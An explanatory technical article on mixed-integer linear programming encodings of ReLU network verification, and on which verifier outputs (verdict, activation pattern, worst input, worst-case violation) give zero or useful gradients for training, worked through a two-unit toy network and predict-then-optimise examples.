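# Why gradients through mixed-integer verification problems are said to be uninformative for training neural networks

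## What is a mixed-integer verification problem, and what would it mean to train on one?

A mixed-integer verification problem is an optimisation problem whose solution determines whether any input in a given set can make a trained neural network produce an unacceptable output. Unlike testing, which tries only some of those inputs, verification covers all of them, even when there are infinitely many. For networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, the problem can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose MILP solvers return a definite answer if given enough time.

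A verifier can find faults in a neural network, so using it during training might also help remove them. Training algorithms adjust a network by following a gradient, so training against a verifier requires the gradient of the verifier's output. Some researchers who work on training with verification say that a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) provides no useful gradient. Judging that claim requires knowing how networks learn, how the MILP encodes a network, and what a verifier returns.

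### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off when its sum is negative. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys how much of linear optimisation therefore applies to neural networks.

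A very small network will serve as the running example:

y = w·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − t), with w = 1 and t = 0.5.

The network has one input, two ReLU units and one output. Training can change w and t, but the −2 is fixed. From here on, "weights" includes biases. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the graph is flat at zero up to x = 0, then forms a tent that peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5 and returns to zero at x = 1.

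Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per weight, and gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each derivative from its weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives along the path from a weight to the loss. Suppose the target at x = 0.8 is 0. The network outputs y = 0.8 − 2·0.3 = 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, and its derivative with respect to y is 0.4. The output changes by 0.8 per unit of w and by 2 per unit of t, so the loss has derivatives 0.4·0.8 = 0.32 with respect to w and 0.4·2 = 0.8 with respect to t. A step of size 0.1 gives w = 0.968 and t = 0.42, and the output at x = 0.8 drops from 0.2 to about 0.014.

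Now suppose the target output at x = −0.5 is 0.3. Both units are off at that input, so both derivatives are zero even though the squared error is 0.09. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and it would do so however large the error was.

### Requirements over a whole set of inputs

The losses above concern single inputs, whereas a safety requirement concerns a whole region of inputs. The best-studied case is the robustness of an image classifier, which requires that no image differing from a given one by at most ε in any pixel receives a different label. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this as maximising, over all allowed images, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. If the maximum is below zero, the network is robust at that image. Requirements in control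 engineering have the same form. The network steers a machine, the input region contains the states the machine may be in, and the outputs must stay out of an unsafe region.

In the running example, the input set is the interval from −1 to 1, and an output y is unsafe if y ≥ c, where c = 0.4. A tester who tried x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would find no output above 0.25 and might stop there, missing the unsafe inputs, which all lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

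In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) points out that the weights are the variables during training. When one optimises over a trained network, as in verification, the weights are constants and the input varies. Training on a verifier nests one problem inside the other. An inner search looks for the worst-case input, and an outer search adjusts the weights to make that worst case less bad.

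### One ReLU unit as linear constraints

The only obstacle to writing the inner search as a linear program is the kink in the ReLU. A binary variable removes it. Let z be the sum that enters the unit, h the unit's output, and δ a variable that may only be 0 or 1. Suppose also that z provably stays between a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0 for every input in the set. Then h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when some δ satisfies

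h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·δ, h ≤ z − L·(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the unit is on. The last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The third constraint becomes h ≤ U, which holds anyway. When δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive. The last constraint becomes h ≤ z − L, which holds anyway because z is never below L.

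Operations researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used to switch a constraint off. Here −L and U replace M. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the version with separate lower and upper bounds, and *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) still uses the same four inequalities.

The bounds can come from interval arithmetic, which pushes the smallest and largest possible values through the network layer by layer. In the example, the first unit receives x, which lies between −1 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The constraints are therefore:

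- for the first unit, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ δ1, h1 ≤ x + 1 − δ1;
- for the second unit, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x − 0.5, h2 ≤ 0.5·δ2, h2 ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − δ2);
- for the variables, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with δ1 and δ2 each 0 or 1.

The objective, which completes the verification program, is to maximise h1 − 2·h2 − 0.4, the amount by which the output exceeds the threshold.

If the bounds show that z never changes sign on the input set, the unit is stable and needs no binary variable. If the input set were 0.6 to 1, both units would always be on and the program would be an ordinary linear one. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which they credit partly to the large share of units that were stable on the small input sets they used. For one handwritten-digit classifier and perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and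 proved robustness for the rest.

### Solving the program

A list of which units are on and which are off is an activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a plain linear function on the inputs that produce it, and finding the worst of those inputs is easy. Two units allow four patterns:

| δ1, δ2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output there | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
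| 1, 0 | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5, at x = 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5, at x = 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | none | – | – |

The worst input is x = 0.5, where y = 0.5, and the largest violation is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

Listing every pattern soon becomes impractical, because each additional unstable unit can double the list, so solvers use branch and bound instead. They start with the LP relaxation, a linear program that drops the whole-number requirement and lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1. Dropping a requirement can only enlarge the set of permitted points, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one. If a δ is fractional in the relaxed solution, the solver splits the problem in two, setting that δ to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and relaxes each branch in turn. It discards any branch whose relaxed maximum does not beat the best whole-number solution found so far, and stops when no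 branches remain.

In the example, a fractional δ1 allows h1 to rise as high as (x + 1)/2, which is well above ReLU(x) over most of the interval. The relaxed maximum is y = 0.75, at x = 0.5 and δ1 = 0.75. The solver then splits on δ1. Setting δ1 = 0 forces x ≤ 0, where the maximum output is 0. Setting δ1 = 1 forces h1 = x, and the relaxed maximum becomes y = 0.5 at x = 0.5. The real network attains this value, so the solver has found the true maximum after solving three linear programs.

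The relaxation is useful by itself because it takes little compute and its maximum is never below the true one. If the threshold were 0.8, the relaxed maximum of 0.75 would prove the network safe. With a threshold of 0.6, the network is still safe because its true maximum is 0.5, but the relaxation cannot prove this because 0.75 is above the threshold. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it resolves every such case, and incomplete if it uses an outer approximation and cannot resolve some of them.

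How far the relaxed maximum overshoots depends on the bounds L and U. If the first unit has bounds of −10 and 10, which are valid but loose, the exact program still returns 0.5, but the relaxed maximum rises to 5.25. Huchette and colleagues note that the relaxation of the big-M encoding can be arbitrarily bad, but that this does not happen for a single unit with one input and tight bounds. With tight bounds, each unit in the example has the best possible relaxation on its own, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.75 appears only when the two units are combined.

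### What a verifier returns

"The result of the verification program" can mean four different things, and the argument about gradients depends on which one is meant.

The *verdict* is the yes/no answer, safe or unsafe. A verifier can produce it without looking for the worst case. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes this version, in which the unsafe region is a constraint and the objective is "maximize 0". The network is unsafe if any point satisfies the constraints and safe if none does. In the example, a solver that happened to find x = 0.42 could stop and return "unsafe", though the violation there is only 0.02. The verdict is the same whether a network barely crosses the threshold or overshoots it a hundredfold.

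With a real objective, the solver also returns the solution, meaning the values of the variables at the optimum. These include the *worst input*, x = 0.5, and the *activation pattern* at that input, which the binary variables encode. Here the pattern is δ1 = 1 with δ2 either 0 or 1. The second unit receives exactly zero at x = 0.5, so both values of δ2 satisfy the constraints, and which one is returned depends on the solver's internals.

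The *worst-case violation* is the optimal value of the objective, here 0.1. Its sign shows whether the property holds. Huchette and colleagues remark that a solver working on a robustness problem can stop once it has determined the sign, which saves time but leaves the size of the violation unknown.

### Using the answer as a loss

To train on any of these quantities, one would solve the program for the current weights, differentiate the quantity with respect to the weights, take a small step, and solve again. The program has to be rebuilt after each step because its objective and constraints depend on the weights. In the example, w appears in the objective as w·h1, and t appears in the constraints of the second unit, both directly (h2 ≥ x − t) and through the bounds −1 − t and 1 − t.

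The chain rule gives the derivative as a product of three factors: the derivative of the loss with respect to the solver's output, of that output with respect to the program's coefficients, and of those coefficients with respect to the weights. Mandi and Guns (2020), in *Interior Point Solving for LP-based prediction+optimisation*, write out this product for a related task, in which a network predicts the costs in a planning problem and a solver then picks the best plan. The first and last factors are routine to compute, but the middle one, the derivative through the solver, is difficult.

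The training objective depends on which quantity the loss uses. For the verdict, one would score unsafe as 1 and safe as 0 and minimise the score, perhaps averaged over many input sets. This would require the derivative of the score with respect to w or t. For the activation pattern, the loss would penalise particular units for being on at the worst input. Few people would want that for its own sake, but the binary variables are part of the solution, so any loss on the whole solution includes them. For the worst input, the loss might reward moving it from x = 0.5 towards a part of the input set that the machine rarely visits. This would require the derivative of the worst input with respect to the weights.

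The worst-case violation is the most natural candidate, since the goal is to bring it below zero. To differentiate it, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) solves the inner program to optimality, fixes the binary variables at their optimal values, and keeps only the active constraints, those that hold with equality. This leaves a system of linear equations A·s = b in the continuous variables s, with objective c·s + d, where c is now a vector of coefficients, not the safety threshold. The objective's value is then c·A⁻¹·b + d. All four coefficients are explicit functions of the weights, so ordinary backpropagation through the formula gives a gradient. According to the paper, this gradient is well defined only if a tiny change in the weights does not alter the set of active constraints or the optimal binary values.

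In practice, the training loss would usually be a prediction loss plus a multiple of the violation. Minimising the violation alone can produce a useless network. With w = 0, the example's output never rises above zero, so the network is safe but no longer produces the tent shape. Combining the two terms can create a conflict, since reducing one may increase the other. In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik raise this problem with methods that repair unsafe controllers using training signals from verification, and add that such methods have no guarantee of success.

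The same two engineers, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had built a method of that kind a year earlier. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) want to train a ReLU network until the exact set of outputs it can reach from a given input set avoids an unsafe region. They can state the check as a MILP, but in its basic form it is a yes/no feasibility problem with no measure of how unsafe the network is. Adding an objective would supply such a measure, and the chain rule could then be used to compute gradients from the loss through the MILP to the weights. They reject this approach because, they argue, the optima of a MILP can stay unchanged when its parameters change slightly, so the gradient is either zero or non-existent, and in both cases "uninformative". They cite Mandi and Guns, who had written that the gradient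 of a MILP's solution, the plan that the solver picks, is "either 0 or undefined". "Optima" can also mean the optimal value, which in the running example is the violation of 0.1.

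## Why can the solution of an integer program stay fixed when its parameters change?

Suppose someone can take one of two items, worth 3 and 2, and wants the one worth more. As an integer program, the task is to maximise c1·x1 + c2·x2, where x1 + x2 = 1, both variables are 0 or 1, and the item values (c1, c2) are (3, 2). The solution is (1, 0), which means taking the first item. It is still (1, 0) when the values are (3.1, 2), (2.5, 2) or (300, 2), or any other pair in which the first number is larger. Small changes to the values (3, 2) therefore leave the solution the same, so its derivatives with respect to those values are 0. At a tie such as (2, 2), the solution has no derivative because it jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value passes the other.

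The optimal value can change even when the solution stays fixed. It equals max(c1, c2), which is 3 at payoffs of (3, 2). Raising the first payoff by 0.1 raises the value by 0.1, and a small change in the second payoff has no effect, so the gradient of the value is (1, 0). This gradient equals the solution because, as long as the first item stays optimal, the value is c1·1 + c2·0, a linear function of the payoffs whose coefficients are the solution. At a tie, the value has a kink but no jump.

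A ReLU's output is the optimal value of an integer program that maximizes δ·z, where δ can be 0 or 1. The best δ is a step function of z, so its derivative is zero except at z = 0, where it is undefined. Networks with ReLUs can still be trained because backpropagation differentiates the value δ·z, whose derivative with respect to z is δ.

### Objectives that share a solution

An integer program has finitely many candidate solutions if its variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. When the program maximises c·y, where c is the objective vector, a candidate y is optimal if c·(y − y′) ≥ 0 for every other candidate y′. For a single y′, the vectors c that satisfy this inequality fill one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The vectors that satisfy it for every y′ form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The candidates' cones together cover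 the whole space of objectives and overlap only where candidates tie.

If the chooser may also take nothing, there are three candidate solutions, each optimal in its own cone in the plane of payoffs. Taking nothing is optimal when neither payoff is positive, the first item when c1 ≥ 0 and c1 ≥ c2, and the second when c2 ≥ 0 and c2 ≥ c1. The point (3, 2) lies in the first item's cone, about 0.71 from the nearest boundary, the line c1 = c2. Any change in the payoffs shorter than that distance does not change the solution.

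Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, conclude more generally that a solver minimising a linear cost over a finite set is a piecewise constant function of the costs, because it can return only finitely many answers. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, where slightly lengthening a road usually leaves the best tour unchanged but occasionally alters it drastically. They add that the difficulty is a zero gradient, not non-differentiability. The gradient exists almost everywhere, since the boundaries between the regions where the answer is constant have no volume.

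The same paper gives a short proof that the optimal value is continuous and piecewise linear in the costs, because it is the smallest of finitely many linear functions. For the assignment problem, which pairs up two lists at the lowest total cost, *How to Backpropagate through Hungarian in Your DETR?* (2022) recommends using this property because one can often write the loss in terms of the optimal value. *Differentiable Combinatorial Losses through Generalized Gradients of Linear Programs* (2019) extends the idea to problems whose parameters also enter the constraints. It defines a generalised gradient of the optimal value using a linear program equivalent to the integer one.

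### When the constraints change

In the two-item example, the solution stays fixed even without the integer requirement. If x1 and x2 can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the solution at payoffs of (3, 2) is still (1, 0), since any split earns less. The permitted region of a linear program has finitely many corners, or vertices, and the optimum is usually at one of them. According to *Linear programming on non-compact polytopes and the Kuratowski convergence* (2018), a vertex stays optimal as long as the cost vector stays inside that vertex's cone. In the paper's economic interpretation, a producer can work out how far prices may drift before the production plan has to change. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) accordingly describes the solver's derivative with respect to the costs as "either zero or undefined" for both linear and integer programs.

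Continuous and integer programs respond differently when their constraints change. Suppose we maximise z subject to z ≤ b. If z can be any real number, the solution is z = b, so it changes whenever b does. If z must be an integer, the solution is ⌊b⌋, the largest integer no greater than b. This solution stays at 2 as b rises from 2.1 to 2.9, and becomes 3 when b reaches 3. Its derivative with respect to b is 0 when b is not an integer and does not exist when b is an integer.

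*CombOptNet* (Paulus, Rolínek and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference between linear and integer programs through their active constraints. A linear program's solution typically solves the system of equations that its active constraints form, so it moves smoothly with their coefficients. An integer program's solution need not touch any constraint. For example, if we maximize an integer z subject to z ≤ b with b = 2.5, the solution z = 2 leaves a slack of 0.5, even though only this constraint rules out z = 3. The solution of a pure integer program is therefore piecewise constant jointly in the objective, the constraint coefficients and the right-hand sides.

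The solution can also stay fixed when constraint coefficients change, as in a knapsack problem, an example Paulus and colleagues also use. Suppose a knapsack holds 10 units, and three items have sizes 4, 5 and 7 and values 5, 6 and 8. The best load is the first two items, which take up 9 units and are worth 11. It stays the best if the knapsack grows to 10.9 or the third item shrinks to 6.1. If the knapsack grows to 11 or the third item shrinks to 6, the first and third items fit together and become the best load, worth 13.

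In these examples, where the parameters are in the constraints, the optimal value also stays fixed and then jumps, as the solution does. The knapsack's value stays at 11 and then jumps to 13. In the program that finds the largest whole number up to b, the solution is also the value, so the value is flat except for jumps of 1. Differentiating the value instead of the solution therefore reliably helps only when the parameters are in the objective. When they are in the constraints, whether this helps depends on the rest of the program, particularly on whether it has continuous variables.

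### The optimal value of a mixed-integer program

The value function of an optimisation problem gives the optimal value as a function of the right-hand sides, with the objective and the constraint matrix held fixed. *Constructive Characterizations of the Value Function of a Mixed-Integer Program* (Blair and Jeroslow, 1981) compares the value functions of three classes of minimisation program. For a linear program, the value function is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it can have kinks but no jumps where the program is feasible. Pure integer programs require only one more operation, rounding up to the next whole number. Blair and Jeroslow call the functions built from linear functions through sums, non-negative multiples, maxima and rounding up Gomory functions. The rounding produces the flat stretches and the jumps.

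Mixed-integer programs escape even this class. Blair and Jeroslow prove it with an example that also bears on the question of gradients. With the letters changed slightly, it is to minimise r + s subject to

x − y + r − s = b,

where x and y are non-negative whole numbers and r and s are non-negative numbers of any kind. The difference x − y can equal any whole number at no cost, and r or s pays for whatever distance to b is left. The optimal value is therefore the distance from b to the nearest whole number. At b = 2.3, x − y is 2, r is 0.3 and the value is 0.3. At b = 2.4, x − y is still 2, but r and the value have both risen to 0.4. So the whole-number part of the solution has derivative 0, while the continuous part and the optimal value have derivative 1. Between 2.5 and 3 the value falls again, with derivative −1. It is nowhere flat and it never jumps.

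Removing s from the program brings back the jumps without the flat stretches. The variable r then has to cover the whole distance from b down to the next whole number, so the value becomes b − ⌊b⌋, a sawtooth that climbs with slope 1 and drops to 0 at each whole number.

| Program | Optimal value | Derivative between breaks | At the breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number z ≤ b | b | 1 | no breaks |
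| Largest whole number z ≤ b | ⌊b⌋ | 0 | jumps |
| Smallest r + s | distance from b to the nearest whole number | 1 or −1 | kinks |
| Smallest r, without s | b − ⌊b⌋ | 1 | jumps |

In *On the Value Function of a Mixed Integer Linear Program*, Ralphs and Guzelsoy state that the value function of a program with one constraint is piecewise linear, and that each piece has one of at most two slopes. In the example, the slopes are 1 and −1, set by the cost of covering a unit of distance with r or with s. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (2018) restates a later theorem of Blair's that the value function of every mixed-integer program with rational data, with any number of constraints, has a closed formula built from finitely many pieces. Each piece is the sum of a Gomory function of a rounded right-hand side and a linear function of the remainder from rounding. Between breaks the rounded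 part is constant, so any slope comes from the linear part.

An older result limits how far the steps can take a value function away from the smooth picture. Blair and Jeroslow (1976), in *The Value Function of a Mixed Integer Program*, proved that the gap between the optimal value G(b) and the value of the LP relaxation stays bounded as b varies. If Δ is the largest gap and K limits how fast the relaxation's value can change, then for any two feasible right-hand sides

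|G(b) − G(b′)| ≤ K·|b − b′| + 2Δ.

The steps therefore stay within a limited distance of a function that a linear program describes. The floor of b, for example, is always within 1 of b. Moving b from 2.5 to 12.5 raises the floor by 10, an average slope of 1, yet the derivative is zero at both ends. A function can depend strongly on a parameter over longer distances even where its gradient is zero, but gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point.

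### What one zero factor does to learning

The concern about zero derivatives comes from predict-then-optimise, the planning task that Mandi and Guns studied. The solver makes a plan using predicted coefficients, and the plan is then carried out under real conditions. *CaVE* (Tang and Khalil, 2023) describes delivery routing, where travel times depend on the weather and the hour and are unknown when the vans leave. When the objective is to be minimised, the natural loss is regret, which is the chosen plan's objective value minus the best plan's, both calculated with the true coefficients.

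The two items are enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the second item is known to pay 2. The first truly pays 1, but a model with a single weight u predicts that it pays u, and u is currently 3. The solver returns the first item, which earns 1 where the other would have earned 2, so the regret is 1. By the chain rule, the derivative of the regret with respect to u is a product of three factors:

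- the derivative of the regret, 2 − x1 − 2·x2, with respect to the solution, which is (−1, −2);
- the derivative of the solution with respect to the predicted payoff, which is (0, 0);
- the derivative of the predicted payoff with respect to u, which is 1.

The product is zero whatever the outer factors are. Gradient descent leaves u at 3 for any step size and any number of steps, although any u below 2 would remove the regret. Averaging over a thousand training examples also gives zero if each example's gradient is zero.

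One could instead train on the squared prediction error (u − 1)². Its derivative at u = 3 is 4, so a single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.3 would lower u to 1.8 and correct the decision. This is the conventional approach, but Tang and Khalil object that it often leaves substantial regret, especially with little training data.

Differentiating the optimal value instead of the solution does not help either. Under the predicted payoffs, the optimal value is max(u, 2), which has derivative 1 at u = 3. But this value is what the plan would earn if the prediction were right, so raising or lowering it would make the model more optimistic or pessimistic without improving its plans. Regret depends on the true payoffs, and the model's weights affect it only through the solution, so computing the gradient of regret requires the derivative of the solution.

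Adding randomness to a step function does not always give a useful gradient. Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, examines a 2025 method by Geng and colleagues that sets each binary variable to 1 with some probability and minimises the expected penalty. The expected penalty is smooth in the probabilities, but for any single random draw the penalty is a step function, so a gradient computed from draws is 0 most of the time, "making the learning impossible". Geng and colleagues therefore replaced one of the steps with a smooth curve, but they left an on/off factor in place, and Sornwanee shows that this makes their gradient formula wrong. The paper's smallest example is a function that equals p when a random number between 0 and 1 is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Its average is p², which has slope 2p, but the slopes of single draws average only p. They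 omit the effect of the jump moving as p changes, which contributes the other p.

### The problem behind "0 or non-existent"

Chung and Kousik's sentence about uninformative gradients is nearly identical to one in a predict-then-optimise paper, *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2023). The paper considers a shop that must order stock two weeks before delivery, without knowing how much storage space it will have. A model predicts the space, and a first MILP uses the prediction to choose an order, x1. The night before delivery, the shop learns the true space, and a second MILP revises the order to x2, taking into account the wholesaler's surcharge for late changes. From here on, x1 and x2 are whole orders, no longer the two items. The loss, called post-hoc regret, is the cost of the revised order plus the surcharge,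 minus the cost of the order that would have been best if the shop had known the true space from the start.

Suppose the shop orders whole pallets, earns 5 on each and pays 1 for every pallet it adds or cancels late, and the true space is 8.5 pallets. With full knowledge it would order 8. If the model predicts 10.4, the shop orders 10, cancels 2 and has a regret of 2. A prediction of 10.8 leads to the same order and regret. The regret is 1 for predictions between 9 and 10, and 0 for predictions between 8 and 9. As the prediction falls toward 8.5, the loss drops by 1 at each whole number and stays constant in between.

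Hu and colleagues write the derivative of the post-hoc regret R with respect to a network weight w as a sum of two products. With θ̂ for the predicted parameters, here the storage space, it is

dR/dw = (∂R/∂x2)·(∂x2/∂x1)·(∂x1/∂θ̂)·(∂θ̂/∂w) + (∂R/∂x1)·(∂x1/∂θ̂)·(∂θ̂/∂w).

The first product follows the prediction's influence through the revised order, and the second follows its direct effect on the surcharge. Backpropagation supplies ∂θ̂/∂w, and the derivatives of R are easy to compute because the objective and the surcharge are simple functions of the orders. The remaining derivatives, ∂x1/∂θ̂ and ∂x2/∂x1, each run through a MILP. ∂x1/∂θ̂ is the bigger problem because it appears in both products, so the entire sum is zero when it is zero. In the pallet example, ∂R/∂x1 is 1 because each surplus pallet costs 1 to cancel, but the formula multiplies this derivative by zero, which removes the information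 needed to train the model.

Hu and colleagues write that a MILP's optima "may not change" under small changes in its parameters, so the gradients "can be" 0 or non-existent. They are right to hedge, because continuous variables can change with the parameters. If the shop sold grain by weight, a prediction of 10.4 would produce an order of 10.4, ∂x1/∂θ̂ would be 1, and the regret would fall steadily as the prediction improved. One of their benchmarks, the purchase of ores for an alloy, is a linear program with continuous variables like these and unknown parameters in the constraints. A zero gradient is certain only for variables that must be whole numbers. In a program with both kinds, the continuous variables may change or stay fixed.

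For training, Hu and colleagues replace both MILPs with smoothed relaxations, whose solutions have useful derivatives. One of their tests was a weekly roster for 15 nurses with uncertain numbers of patients. The method's post-hoc regret was at least 7.61% below that of every conventional prediction method when the penalty for late changes was lowest, and at least 62.49% below when it was highest. They took the patient numbers from an unrelated scheduling competition because they could not find suitable hospital data.

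Tang and Khalil avoid the zero gradient differently, with a loss that measures the angle between the predicted cost vector and a cone of cost vectors for which the truly best plan is optimal. This angle changes smoothly even when the plan does not, and training never requires solving the integer program. In their first version, the gradient still vanished as the prediction neared the cone's surface from outside, so they instead aimed for a point inside the cone.

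Both methods exist because the regret of a plan is computed from parameters that the solver was not given. A verification program has no hidden parameters, so a training loss can use the program's optimal value directly.

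## Which outputs of a verification program stay fixed when the weights change?

The tent network is small enough that every output of its verification program has a formula in w and t. When w is between 0 and 2 and t is between 0 and 1, the network's output rises with slope w until x = t and then falls, so the worst input is x = t and the output there is w·t. The derivatives below follow by elementary algebra. Neither they nor the later small worked examples come from a published source unless the text names one.

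| Output of the verifier | Formula | At w = 1, t = 0.5 | Derivative in w | Derivative in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | unsafe if w·t ≥ 0.4 | unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | δ1 = 1, δ2 = 0 or 1 | δ1 = 1, δ2 = 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst input | t | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case violation | w·t − 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The claim that the gradient is zero or non-existent is right about the first two rows, because the verdict is a step function of the weights, and so is an average of verdicts over many input sets. For example, lowering w from 1 to 0.81 removes 95% of the violation, but the verdict stays "unsafe" until w drops below 0.8.

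The activation pattern at the worst input is piecewise constant in w. It stays the same for every w between 0 and 2. When w is above 2, the output keeps rising after x = t, so the worst input jumps to x = 1, where both units are on.

The worst input is also part of the solution, but it is a continuous variable and moves with t. In a larger network with n inputs, finding the worst input for a fixed activation pattern is a linear program, so a solution can be found at a vertex, where n equations hold. Each equation either places the input on an edge of the input set or requires some unit to receive exactly zero. Only the second kind of equation depends on the weights. A worst image in which every pixel has moved by the full ε is at a corner of the input set and stays there under small changes in the weights. In the tent network, the worst input is the point where the second unit switches on,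 which depends on t but not on w.

The worst-case violation changes with either weight. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes w to 0.95 and t to 0.4, which lowers the peak of the tent from 0.5 to 0.38 and makes the network safe.

### Why the violation cannot jump

The knapsack's value was flat between jumps because its parameters were in the constraints. The violation is not flat in this way, although t is also in the constraints of the verification program. For any given x, the ReLU constraints leave exactly one possible value for h1 and one for h2, so they only compute the network's output. The program therefore maximizes y − 0.4 over the inputs from −1 to 1, and that interval is the same whatever the weights are. Changing w or t cannot add or remove an input in the way that changing an item's size can make a knapsack load impossible.

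If a change in the weights alters the output by at most η at every input in the set, the violation also changes by at most η, because the old worst input still gives at least the old maximum minus η and no input gives more than the old maximum plus η. In the tent network, changing w by Δw alters the output by at most |Δw|, and changing t by Δt alters it by at most 2·|Δt|. The same argument covers any ReLU network on a bounded input set, with different constants.

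The argument assumes that the program is rebuilt correctly at each step. Otherwise, the set of inputs could depend on the weights. For example, if t fell to 0.4 but the second unit kept its old upper bound of 0.5, the program would silently drop every input above 0.9, because the unit would receive more than 0.5 for those inputs.

A continuous function can still be flat, so continuity alone does not make the violation useful for training. But most networks add a trainable bias to their output. Raising that bias by 0.01 raises the output at every input, and therefore the violation, by 0.01, so the derivative of the violation with respect to the output bias is exactly 1, whatever the other weights are. In a classifier, raising the right class's bias by 0.01 lowers the violation by 0.01. For networks like these, the gradient of the worst-case violation is never entirely zero.

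### The envelope theorem

The other derivatives follow from a general result that economists call the envelope theorem. The derivative of an optimal value with respect to a parameter equals the derivative of the objective with the solution held fixed. In machine learning the usual version is Danskin's theorem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it to justify adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the most damaging perturbation that a search finds for each image.

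Write θ for the weights, X for the input set and V(θ) for the maximum of g(θ, x) over all x in X. The theorem requires that X be compact (closed and bounded, for a set of inputs like ours) and that it not depend on θ. It also requires that g have a gradient in θ for every x, and that this gradient vary continuously with θ and x together. Then V is continuous and has a slope in every direction d, namely the largest value of d·∇θg(θ, x*) among all the worst inputs x*. If there is only one worst input,

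∇V(θ) = ∇θg(θ, x*).

If x* stays fixed while the weights change, the output at x* can never exceed the new maximum, and it equals the maximum at the original weights. The maximum minus this output therefore has a minimum of zero at the original weights. If both functions have derivatives there, the derivative of the difference must be zero, so the two derivatives are equal.

This reasoning does not require the choices to form a continuous range, so binary variables alone do not invalidate it. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, show that the formula holds for any choice set, wherever the value function is differentiable. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, also allows any choice set and proves that the formula is equivalent to a first-order condition.

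Economists had already studied whole-number choices separately, because the textbook derivation of the envelope formula relies on the marginal gain from changing the choice being zero at the optimum, and it need not be zero when the choice is the number of children or factories. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, prove that if the payoff is strictly concave in the choice, the formula still holds whenever the best whole number is unique. In one of their examples, a whole number n is chosen to maximise −(n − θ)², with θ between 1 and 2. For θ below 1.5, the best choice is n = 1. At θ = 1.3, the solution has derivative 0, while the optimal value, −(θ − 1)², has derivative −0.6. At θ = 1.5, the choices 1 and 2 tie, and the optimal value has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Sah and Zhao show that such one-sided slopes always exist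 in their setting.

The formula works for w on the tent network as it stands. With x held at 0.5, the output is 0.5·w, so its derivative with respect to w is 0.5, as in the table.

Danskin's theorem fits an exact verifier better than it fits adversarial training, because a solver that runs to optimality finds the true maximum. Adversarial training usually looks for the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent, a local search that can stop at a lower local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, but that the training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues get around the problem by treating the local maximum as the true maximum over a smaller region.

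### A worst input on a ReLU boundary

For t, the formula breaks down. Hold x at 0.5 and change only t:

| t | Output at x = 0.5 | Largest output over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The largest output has a constant slope of 1. The output at the fixed input has slope 2 below t = 0.5 and slope 0 above it, so it has no derivative at t = 0.5, where the envelope theorem requires one.

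The derivative of the output with respect to t is twice the derivative of the second ReLU. At the worst input, x = t, that ReLU receives exactly zero, where its derivative is undefined. Automatic differentiation software assigns a value by convention, usually 0, so backpropagation gives 0 for t. If the software assigned 1 instead, backpropagation would give 2. Both differ from the true derivative of the worst-case output with respect to t, which is 1.

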